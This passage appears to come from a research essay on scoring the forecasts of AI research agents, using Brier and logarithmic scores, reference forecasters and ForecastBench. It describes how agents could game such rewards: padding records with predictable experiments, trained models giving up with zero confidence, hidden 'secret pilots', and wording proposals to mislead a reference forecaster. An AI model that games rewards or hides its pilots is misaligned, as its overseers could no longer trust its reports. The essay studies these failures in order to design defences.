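Sempere and Lawsen show that if the current average Brier score is b², with b below 0.5, any forecast between b and 1 − b makes the average worse whether or not the event occurs. The padded agent's average is 0.05, so b is about 0.22. An honest forecast of 0.6 on the open question would worsen that average, since it scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. People can feel this incentive too. In *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, a forecaster reports being put off highly uncertain questions after starting to use a prediction tool with colleagues.

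Summing the Brier rewards instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip the open question, because every forecast adds to the total, and this one adds 0.76 on average. But the agent still gains from padding, since the ten real forecasts total 7.9 and the forty easy ones add 39.6. If the agent can run only a fixed number of experiments, the sum and the average favour the same ones, because each open question takes the place of a known result. Summing losses is worse, because an agent that proposes nothing gets a perfect total of zero.

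The difference between sums and averages also matters when forecasters compete. Sempere and Lawsen consider a score that subtracts the other forecasters' average loss from the forecaster's own. If the platform averages this score over questions, a forecaster should skip any question where it expects a smaller advantage than usual, perhaps because everyone is nearly right. If the platform adds the scores up, a forecaster who knows nothing should still enter every question and copy the average forecast. Suppose the other two forecasters say 0.4 and 0.8, so the copier says 0.6. If the event occurs, the copier loses 0.16 and the others lose an average of 0.20. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.40, so the copier gains 0.04 in both cases.

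### Predictable experiments worth running

Good researchers also run experiments with predictable results. Online companies often test a change by showing the old version to some users and the new version to others. In an A/A experiment, both groups get the same version, so any difference is due to chance. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses A/A experiments to measure how often a metric gives a false positive. At the usual 5% significance level, forecasting a false positive with probability 0.05 has an expected loss of only 0.05. But if a metric gives false positives 12% of the time, the company learns not to trust it.

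A sanity check can be valuable even when it will almost certainly pass. If it takes one hour of computing and has a 1% chance of catching a bug that would waste 1,000 hours, it saves ten hours on average. Repeating it forty times on unchanged code would only pad the agent's accuracy score, so gaming may be easier to see in the agent's overall record than in any single proposal.

A strict threshold can be a sign of care. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it is more than twice the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between seeds. A true difference of one standard deviation would pass only about 20% of the time, so failure is a fairly safe forecast. The paper applies the rule even where a looser one would have allowed stronger claims, and notes that three seeds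 can rule out only a large effect. An agent could register the same threshold to make failure predictable.

Pilots are also normal, and the secret pilot is dishonest because the agent hides it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends running about ten seeds first to work out how many the full experiment needs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* encourages pilots but says researchers should disclose them. It also allows researchers to plan changes in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

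A simple cut-off on predictability would therefore reject some useful experiments and accept some poor ones. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, planned to remove questions that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. This filter would remove the "at least −3" threshold, but it would also reject the useful sanity check and accept the test with 6% power. Bosse and colleagues also wanted questions whose forecasts should improve with more research and better judgement. This standard would exclude both the coin toss and the known result, but a question can meet it and still not be worth an experiment.

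### Obvious ideas and obvious results

An experiment is trivially predictable if an informed outsider could forecast its result, whether or not many researchers would have thought of the idea. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy's agent tried changes such as adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Any researcher might have suggested that, but nobody knew in advance which 20 of the 700 changes would help. A completely new idea can still have a predictable result if it is almost certain to fail.

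Evaluators of research ideas sometimes rate these qualities separately. The instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) include separate questions about a hypothesis's novelty and how believable it is given existing knowledge. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared research ideas from people and from AI after researchers had carried them out. Across 181 reviews, the human ideas scored significantly higher for effectiveness but not for novelty. The evidence is weak because no difference was significant when each of the 43 ideas counted only once.

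A reward for novelty would not stop an agent from gaming its forecasts, because the agent could invent strange methods and correctly predict that none of them would work. The reward would also discourage replications, even when nobody knows whether the original finding will hold up.

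## Evidence from trained models, research agents and human forecasters

Reinforcement learning has already produced this kind of gaming in question answering. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. When the reward depended only on how well the confidence matched the outcome, the models almost stopped giving correct answers. Instead, they gave wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which matched the outcome perfectly. The training method RLCR closes this loophole by rewarding correct answers.

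### Answers that are sure to be wrong

The three models were Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and a small version of Gemma 4. The questions came from four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. In HotpotQA, each question comes with ten short texts, and the model needs two of them to answer it. HotpotQA-Modified removes two texts from each question. A question is easy if the model needed neither removed text, medium if it needed one, and hard if it needed both and must now answer from memory.

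Each reward gave a point for a correct answer, subtracted the Brier or logarithmic loss on the stated confidence, or did both. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training with each reward.

| Reward | HotpotQA | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 67.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 65.0% | 66.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
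| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 65.1% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 64.7% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows are pure accuracy rewards. The Brier version differs from the Brier reward in the research loop only by a constant of 1, which cancels when the training program compares attempts with each other.

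A point for correctness protects the model only if the forecasting penalty is small enough. Suppose the model has a chance p of answering correctly and states its confidence honestly. With the doubled Brier loss, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, it is −0.12. A reply that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so it pays better than an honest attempt at any question the model would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic loss, the break-even point is a 65% chance of being right. With a single Brier loss the expected reward is p², which is never negative, so an honest attempt always pays at least as well. (Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for this.)

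As expected from this arithmetic, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy most, proportionally, on hard questions. Compared with training on correctness alone, it lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified from 0.63 to 0.53 on easy questions, from 0.43 to 0.23 on medium ones and from 0.21 to 0.10 on hard ones.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the model's behavior with three hand-picked questions from the last step of training. Qwen 2.5 attempted each question eight times. On the first, it named the same company every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On the second, it guessed an answer twice with similar confidence, and the other six times it replied "Unknown" or something like it, with a confidence of 0. On the third, it gave up all eight times.

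The other two models also learned to decline to answer. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 declined 6% of the time after training on correctness alone and 53% of the time after training with the doubled Brier loss. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.3% and 67%. Before any of this training, Qwen 3 already declined 27% of the time and Gemma 4 declined 42% of the time, so the reward could reinforce an existing tendency.

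Declining to answer can be sensible when the necessary texts are missing, but Qwen 2.5 could answer a fifth of the hard questions correctly when the reward favored attempting them. Under the doubled penalty, it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

Meanwhile, its forecasts appeared to improve. On HotpotQA-Modified, its average Brier loss fell from 0.204 with the single Brier penalty to 0.119 with the doubled one, 0.042 with the logarithmic penalty and 0.0001 with the Brier loss alone. The chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 75% with the single penalty to 89% with the doubled one and 97% with the logarithmic one. Choosing a reward by these measures alone would therefore have favored the most damaging ones.

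Models did not always give up when they had an incentive to. Under the doubled penalty, accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA and BigMath. Qwen 2.5 could answer about two thirds of those questions, well above the break-even point of 50%, but only 42% of the questions in the two datasets where accuracy dropped. This difference does not fully explain the result, because the doubled penalty also barely changed accuracy on the hardest third of BigMath, where the model got only 32% right. Gemma 4 also kept trying under the logarithmic penalty, although giving up would often have had a higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

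### From answers to experiments

In these tests, the model chooses an answer and then forecasts how it will turn out, as it would with an experiment in the research loop. Replying "Unknown" is like choosing an experiment that is sure to fail. The tests therefore show that ordinary reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule can teach even a small model to choose outcomes it can predict, without anyone suggesting that it do so.

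The incentive to be predictable may be stronger for a research agent. The models in these tests could not choose their questions, so they could become predictable only by failing, whereas a research agent can also pick experiments that are sure to succeed. A reward for forecast accuracy alone also gives no credit for correct answers, so it resembles the last two rows of the table, where answer accuracy collapsed on every dataset.

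However, giving up on a question takes one word, while a research proposal has to look like an experiment, and even a simple check could reject an empty one. The agent would have to find proposals that are both plausible and predictable, and training may reinforce such proposals more slowly because they are rarer.

The damage would also be harder to see. The falling accuracy exposed the problem at once because a wrong answer is clearly a failure. But the absence of a registered event can still be a useful finding, so a laboratory might be pleased with an agent that correctly predicted one negative result after another.

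### What research agents propose without the reward

Kanke's study recorded what agents propose when nobody rewards their forecasts, which gives a baseline for recognising gaming in a trained agent. Kanke gave six recent models seven language-processing papers, all first posted in August or September 2026, so that there was little follow-up work to copy. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies.

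Each time, the agent read the paper, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments, each with a registered event. After these were fixed, it forecast every event and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. A separate model then ran all of them, including those ranked last, with each attempt limited to 45 minutes on one GPU. One agent produced nothing because the provider refused its requests. Of the remaining 415 experiments, 412 produced a result.

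Three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, audited the results, and those two also searched for earlier work. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper with an idea that few researchers would have listed. Most of the experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction.

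Many of the proposed experiments were obvious. Kanke asked each of the six models to read only the paper and list ten follow-up experiments, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. On one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in its appendix, whether they worked alone or as teams.

Their results were much less obvious. The agents' average Brier loss was 0.192, but it should have been close to 0.01 if they had mostly proposed trivially predictable experiments. A well-calibrated forecaster would get a loss of about 0.192 by giving events a probability of about 0.75, so the typical event was harder to predict than the informed question in the example menu but easier than the open question. The agents had been told that an experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance, which probably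 helped, but an accuracy reward would give them an incentive to choose experiments with obvious outcomes.

Agents tended to favour experiments that went on to succeed. The registered event occurred for 47% of the experiments they ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. An agent seeking predictable results would have preferred the opposite order, because if it knew only these rates, its expected loss would be 0.25 on the experiments ranked first and 0.21 on those ranked last.

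Habit explains some of the ranking. The agents tended to write down their obvious ideas first, and 47% of the time their top choice was the first experiment they had written. The auditors also ranked sound experiments higher when the event occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer, so the agents' preference for likely successes was not necessarily poor judgement.

### The same forecaster on different experiments

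Kanke also had all six models forecast every experiment from only the paper and the five registrations, which lets us compare the same forecaster's results on different experiments. The table shows the results for two of the forecasters. The third column is the loss from giving every experiment in a set the same probability, equal to how often the events in that set occurred.

| Experiments proposed by | Event rate | Loss from forecasting that rate | Loss of Claude Opus 5.5 | Loss of GPT-6 Astra |
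|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.16 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.21 | 0.170 | 0.184 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.21 | 0.173 | 0.163 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.187 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.134 on GPT-6 Astra's experiments and 0.222 on Claude Fable 5.1's. It was almost equally skilled on both sets, beating the constant forecast by about 0.026 on each. The whole gap between its losses comes from the difference in how often the events occurred. All six forecasters did better on GPT-6 Astra's experiments than on Claude Fable 5.1's.

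The choice of experiments affected the loss more than the choice of forecaster did. Across all the experiments, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate single forecaster, with a loss of 0.179, and GPT-6 Luna was the least accurate, with 0.216. But GPT-6 Luna's loss on GPT-6 Astra's experiments was 0.193, and GPT-6 Astra's loss on Claude Opus 5.5's experiments was 0.211, so scoring each forecaster only on those sets would have ranked GPT-6 Luna higher.

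GPT-6 Astra's events were rare because it set strict tests. In 59 of its 70 experiments, it required one end of a confidence interval (the range of values that the data make plausible) to pass the threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 did this once and otherwise mostly compared the measured value with the threshold. Across all the models, the event occurred in 22% of sound experiments with the stricter test and 45% of those with a plain threshold.

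The agents received no reward for accurate forecasts, so they were not gaming one. An accuracy reward would still have favoured GPT-6 Astra's way of writing events, which might have done some good in this case. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both set strict tests, proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. So predictable results do not always go with dull research, although they do in the example menu.

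But a careful, strict test and an uninformative one can get the same score. GPT-6 Luna's events occurred about as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, and Claude Opus 5.5 forecast both sets equally well, but reviewers found informative evidence in 74% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sound experiments and only 38% of GPT-6 Luna's.

The threshold can also determine whether the forecast event occurs in nearly identical experiments. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors disrupt its output more than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three agents registered a gap of at least 5 percentage points, which their results reached. The other agent asked for at least 8 points, and its result fell short. An agent trained on accuracy could exploit this by setting the threshold at 30 points and forecasting that the difference will be smaller.

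Whether an event occurs is a poor guide to whether the experiment was informative. Among the sound experiments, the reviewers found informative evidence in half of those whose events did not occur and inconclusive evidence in a fifth of those whose events did.

These judgements of quality have weaknesses. Models made all of them, and the two models that searched for earlier work often disagreed about what was new. The auditors did better in a small test, catching eight of ten defects that another model had planted and raising no false alarms about the ten originals. The models that forecast the experiments also ranked them, and tended to put obvious follow-ups near the top. A model used to steer an agent away from obvious ideas might therefore also favour them.

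Kanke's study cannot show how the proposals would change under training. Its survey of related work covers models that predict which idea or program will do better, models that forecast numerical results, and systems that register expectations before pilot experiments. It describes no study that trained a research agent on the accuracy of its forecasts and then measured which experiments it chose. The claim that such training would lead to gaming is still inferred from the incentive, the results from question answering, and the range of experiments that agents without this training already propose.

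### AI scientist systems and easy benchmarks

Some research systems already favour easy tests under certain conditions. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take research from first idea to written paper. Their invented task, which neither system could have seen before, was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. They built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to choose four. In one version of the test, every benchmark came with an invented best previous score, higher for easier benchmarks.

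The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks only when it could see the benchmark scores. With the scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without them. An even spread would give 20%. These percentages cover only about a third of the 1,000 research ideas it produced in each version, because the rest named no benchmarks.

It isn't clear why the system chose benchmarks with high scores. It may have chosen them because an easy benchmark makes a good result likely, although it also leaves less room to beat the previous best. Or the system may have treated a high score as a sign of a good benchmark. In either case, it used information about likely results to choose its tests, and a research agent would need the same information to find experiments it can predict.

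Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard benchmarks. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, and removing the scores hardly changed this. Choosing by list order isn't gaming, though it shows little scientific judgement. Training on forecast accuracy could replace this rule with one that gets more reward.

Both systems also let results influence which experiments they kept. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step, which compares finished experiments, five candidates. They then reversed the candidates' test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

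Choosing by test score differs from choosing by forecast accuracy, but a similar step that reported only the experiments whose forecasts came true could automate the overissuing Yamada described.

Such choices may be hard to detect from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify projects with inappropriate benchmark choices, in a collection where half had them. The model was right 57.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing. Adding the system's logs and code raised this to 72.5%, but the model still wrongly flagged 42% of the acceptable projects. An auditor looking for trivially predictable experiments would probably face a similar trade-off, and would need at least the full list of what the agent had tried.

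### Which questions people choose

Human forecasters also often choose their own questions, and their choices can help predict their ability. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) added data on which questions people chose to a statistical model that estimates ability from their forecasts. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, so the added data could improve on estimates based on forecasts alone.

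This result is unexpected if forecasters care only about their average Brier loss, because Sempere and Lawsen's rule implies that those with the best averages should skip the most questions. Perhaps those forecasters enjoyed forecasting more or spent more time on it, and this outweighed any wish to protect their scores.

The finding is about the number of questions people chose, not their difficulty. Good forecasters could have answered more because they were willing to try hard questions or because they added many easy ones. Adding easy questions would look much like an agent padding its record.

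We could infer little about trained agents from even clear evidence that people don't pick easy questions to raise their accuracy scores. A person may take on a hard question out of curiosity or because colleagues want an answer, but an accuracy reward gives an agent no credit for curiosity or for meeting colleagues' needs.

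## Scoring forecasts against a reference forecaster

One way to discourage an agent from proposing obvious experiments is to have a reference forecaster predict the same registered event, and to reward the agent only for predicting it more accurately. The agent would then earn nothing for predictions that anyone could make. The reference forecaster can be a person, another model or a simple rule.

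Raw losses need this kind of correction because they depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that, on its main set of questions, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in seven language models' Brier losses. Differences between models accounted for 0.5%, although seven models are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

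### Subtracting the reference's loss

Suppose the agent gives the informed question a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5. The reference loses 0.25 whatever happens. The agent loses 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Its gain over the reference is therefore 0.21 or −0.39. The event has an 80% chance of occurring, so the expected gain is 0.09.

For a general formula, write r for the reference's forecast, which in the example menu is the outside prior. The reference's expected loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and an honest agent's is p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) cancels, leaving

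expected gain = (p − r)².

An agent that believes p but reports q expects a score of (p − r)² − (q − p)², where r is the reference forecast, so it still does best by reporting its belief. The subtraction keeps the score proper because the agent's forecast cannot change the reference's loss.

Other proper scores work the same way. Gneiting and Raftery call the expected gain the score's divergence. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

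expected gain = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The table shows the results of both formulas for the five example experiments. The fifth column is the Brier gain over a reference forecaster that always assigns a probability of 0.5.

| Experiment | p and r | Brier gain | Logarithmic gain | Brier gain over a constant 0.5 | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
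| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed question | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Secret pilot | 0.99, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

When the reference forecaster is informed, the known result earns nothing, and the informed question now earns more than it does. But the secret pilot earns the most, because the score doesn't distinguish knowledge the agent gained by reasoning from knowledge it gained by seeing results in advance. The open question earns no more than a coin toss, since the agent knows no more about it than the outsider does.

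In the simplified model of training from earlier, 100 updates with the accuracy reward cut the combined chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment from 40% to 13%. The difference reward cuts it to 21%, and the chance of choosing the secret pilot rises to 67%. If the laboratory can remove the secret pilot from the options, so that each of the other four starts at 25%, the difference reward raises the chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment from 50% to 63%. So this remedy helps, provided that something else prevents secret pilots.

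The reference forecast must also use information about the individual experiment. The gain over a constant forecast of 0.5 is (p − 0.5)², which equals the old Brier reward minus 0.75. Subtracting the same amount from every experiment's reward doesn't change their ranking, so an experiment with a known result still earns the most.

### Why a ratio rewards dishonest forecasts

Weather forecasters usually express skill as a ratio. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it as the gain over another forecasting system, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect forecast has a Brier loss of zero, so

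skill score = 1 − (agent's loss ÷ reference's loss).

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast identical to the reference scores 0. This score is easier to interpret than a difference in squared errors, but it is a bad reward if the program computes it separately for each experiment.

Suppose the reference gives an event a probability of 0.1 and the agent believes 0.3. The reference loses 0.81 if the event occurs and only 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the agent's loss by 100 in the second case, which is also the likelier one. An honest forecast of 0.3 scores 0.40 if the event occurs and −8 if it doesn't, for an average of −5.5. The best report is

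q = pr² ÷ (pr² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²),

which here is about 0.005, with an average score of +0.63. The agent thinks the event is three times as likely as the reference does, yet it earns most by reporting about a twentieth of the reference's probability.

The distortion appears even when the two forecasters agree. On the open question, where both assign a probability of 0.6, the agent does best by reporting 0.77. When r is 0.5, the formula gives q = p, so a laboratory that tested the ratio only on events with even odds would not notice the distortion.

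Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Allan Murphy's 1973 finding that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible for the Brier skill score of a whole record as the number of independent forecasts grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, add that a skill score stays proper if the reference's loss depends on neither the forecasts nor the outcomes, such as the long-run loss from a base rate estimated on other data.

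A laboratory could rescale the reward by dividing the difference in losses by a number fixed before the experiment runs, such as r(1 − r), where r is the reference forecaster's probability. Honest forecasts would then still earn the highest expected reward. But this divisor is small when the reference is nearly certain, which raises the reward for predicting events that are almost settled, so the plain difference seems safer.

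### Choosing the reference

Kanke's study of research agents lets readers compare several reference forecasters on the same 415 proposed experiments. The agents' own forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.192.

| Reference | Its Brier loss | Agents' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from the other papers | 0.240 | +0.048 |
| Fresh copy of the agent's model | 0.198 | +0.006 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.179 | −0.013 |
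| Average forecast of six models | 0.179 | −0.013 |

The same forecasts look skilful, ordinary or poor depending on the reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that this is unavoidable for a wide class of proper scores, because such a score can't give every unskilled forecast the same expected result. They conclude that there is no unique benchmark for skill.

A base rate is the easiest reference forecast to produce, and the agents beat it comfortably. But it only describes how often events occur in general. The known result would have an expected gain of 0.38 against a constant forecast of 0.37, the overall rate in Kanke's data, which is more than it would have against 0.5. A separate rate for each type of experiment would be better, but somebody would have to define the types, and the agent could search for experiments that fit their type badly.

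A crowd can judge each experiment on its own. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares every forecast with the median of the 11 before it, all from different people, as a simple way to control for difficulty. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend measuring a model's edge over the human crowd, since a model can match a crowd just by copying it. A benchmark that measures the edge can show the model past market forecasts openly, because repeating them earns nothing. (The program must subtract the loss of the crowd's combined forecast. If it subtracts the average of the members' losses, a copier still makes the small profit described earlier.)

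People are too slow and expensive to forecast thousands of training experiments, so the reference will usually have to be a model. A model may be nearly as accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares models with people who had already excelled in forecasting tournaments. However, the benchmark's questions are about world events and public statistics, not machine-learning experiments.

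A reference that is too weak rewards the agent for choosing predictable experiments, but the strongest available model is not automatically the best reference, because one that is too strong makes predictable experiments the safest choice. In the worked examples the agent's belief is always correct. Real agents make mistakes, and their expected gain is then the reference's squared error minus their own, both measured from the true chance. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, the reference forecasts 0.65 and the agent forecasts 0.6. The agent expects to lose 0.0075, whereas it would lose nothing on an experiment with a known result. An agent that usually loses to its reference is better off choosing experiments on which they agree, and the easiest of those to find are the ones with obvious results.

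A fresh copy of the agent's model avoids both extremes at first. It has the same general knowledge and ability as the agent, so any gain should come from what the agent has learned about this particular experiment. But the copy becomes outdated as training continues. Suppose the agent discovers that an odd data filter always helps. It could propose that filter every day, forecast 0.99 against the old copy's 0.5, and gain 0.24 each time. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to update the copy regularly or show it the results of all earlier experiments.

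### Difficulty adjustment on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has used a correction of this kind on a large scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the institute replaced ordinary Brier scores with a difficulty-adjusted version once forecasters no longer all answered the same questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

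adjusted loss = Brier loss − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The average is the same for every question, so it shifts all losses equally. Half of the questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) found in the benchmark's code that, for these questions, the main leaderboard sets the difficulty equal to the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast is due. This is the difference form, with the market as the reference.

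The other half of the questions come from datasets and have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did on them. The difficulty of a research agent's experiments could be estimated the same way, but only if others forecast them too. If only one forecaster answers a question and does badly, there is no statistical way to tell from that answer whether the question was hard or the forecast was poor.

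The market price is a hard reference to beat. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and tested 527 forecasters against the price they had been shown. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The institute's own baseline models improved a lot when their prompts included the price, but they would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged.

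Subtracting the market's loss also didn't make all questions equally rewarding. When the market's loss rose by 0.1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067, so forecasters scored better relative to the market on questions where its loss was higher. They did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. Their loss relative to the market was 0.035 lower on those questions than on near-certain ones, a difference twice the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market. Among forecasters who roughly matched or beat the market, the difference was 0.013.

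Arithmetic may explain part of this. A reference that gives a 5% event its correct probability has an expected Brier loss of 0.0475, so even a forecaster with perfect foresight can't beat it by more than that on average. On a 50% event, the maximum is 0.25. Paleka and colleagues use the same figures to show that Brier scores reward skill at rare events very little. An agent rewarded for beating the reference would therefore favor experiments whose results the reference is unsure about. This is better than favoring obvious experiments, but the reference may be unsure because the proposal is confusing rather than because the experiment is interesting.

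In March 2026 ForecastBench changed its headline number to an index, 100 × (1 − the square root of the adjusted loss). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds state in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of the scores. A reader rightly objected in the comments that for a single forecast the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards overconfidence. The index is fine for a leaderboard that averages hundreds of forecasts before taking the root, but a training reward should use the adjusted loss itself.

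### How small an honest edge can be

Kanke's comparison with a fresh copy suggests how much an agent can gain without peeking. Each copy worked from only the paper and the registrations, without the code, the agent's reasoning or a literature search. The agents' average Brier loss was still only 0.006 lower than the copies' (95% confidence interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher), so the agents may have had no advantage.

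The study's design probably kept the agents' edge small. A separate model had to carry out each experiment from its registration alone, so the registrations were unusually complete, and Kanke acknowledges that this may account for part of the result. The agents could read papers and code but could not run pilots. About half of the forecasts came from the leaders of agent teams, who worked from their teammates' drafts and had no search tools themselves. Nobody had trained the agents to beat a copy of themselves, and such training might have increased their edge.

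The edge also varied between models. Muse Spark 1.3 beat its copy by 0.025 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.019, while the other four scored within 0.005 of theirs. With about 70 experiments per model, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

Such an edge would be hard to detect. If we treat the experiments as independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that the gain on a single experiment has a standard deviation of about 0.125, some twenty times the average gain. By a rough calculation, a study would then need about 3,400 experiments to detect a true edge of 0.006 with 80% power, eight times as many as Kanke ran. Experiments that a single agent proposed and another model carried out cost roughly $3 each, so a study of that kind would cost about $10,000. If the true edge were 0.021, fewer than 300 experiments would be enough.

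With a few hundred experiments per update, training on the same noisy gains would mostly reinforce luck. Larger advantages are much easier to learn from. About 56 experiments like the informed question would be enough to reveal the agent's advantage, and a handful would be enough with a secret pilot, which gains 0.25 in 99 cases out of 100. If agents can peek, training will probably teach them to do so long before it improves their reasoning.

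### Misleading the reference

The agent can also gain by making the reference's forecast worse. When the agent honestly proposes the experiment with the known result, the reference forecasts 0.99 and the agent gains nothing. If the proposal's wording lowers that forecast to 0.5, the agent's expected gain is 0.24, and at 0.2 it is 0.62, far more than for anything else on the menu.

An agent might be able to mislead the reference forecaster just by leaving something out of its proposal, such as the fact that the model has never seen any legal text. The proposal could also define the result through an unfamiliar statistic or emphasize reasons for failure that don't apply. The agent wouldn't need to intend to deceive, because training would reinforce any wording that happened to make the reference forecaster less accurate.

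Human forecasters face a similar temptation. Sempere and Lawsen point out that tournaments that reward relative accuracy discourage people from sharing what they know, which may be why most forecasts on one large platform come with blank comments. A forecaster could also use puppet accounts to enter bad forecasts and make the crowd's forecast less accurate.

Sempere and Lawsen also describe a suspicious poll from 2017, in which an unknown firm put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator. On a betting site, the price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. A political scientist who looked into the case thought the pollsters mainly wanted attention. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem because forecasting competitions were still small, but a training run gives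 an agent far more chances to learn what makes its reference forecaster wrong.

Several defences would make this harder. The laboratory can require a fixed form, as Kanke did, that specifies the method, the controls and how the result is calculated. A separate model can then run exactly what the form describes, so an agent can't rely on a trick that it left out. The reference can also read the code that will run, search the literature and ask questions. A neutral model could rewrite each proposal before the reference sees it, which would remove slanted wording but couldn't restore missing facts.

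The laboratory could also train the reference on past results. If the agent's supposedly uncertain events keep occurring, the reference will learn to give them higher probabilities. But an agent that has run a secret pilot can get around this by tossing a coin to decide whether to register the event it saw or its opposite. Half of its registered events then occur, and the reference can do no better than assign each one a probability of 0.5.

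Full disclosure is the most direct defence against peeking. If the reference forecaster is given the pilot's result, it also forecasts 0.99 and the agent's gain disappears. The agent can still run pilots to improve its experiments. The laboratory would have to record every computation automatically, because an agent that hides its pilots is unlikely to list them all when asked.

However, disclosing too much can remove the reward for good thinking. If the reference also reads the agent's reasoning about the informed question and finds it convincing, it will forecast 0.8, and the agent will earn nothing. A sensible compromise is to share all data and results but withhold the agent's reasoning until the reference has made its forecast. The two are not always easy to separate, because an agent's notes can mix measurements with the conclusions it draws from them.

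### Severe tests and bets

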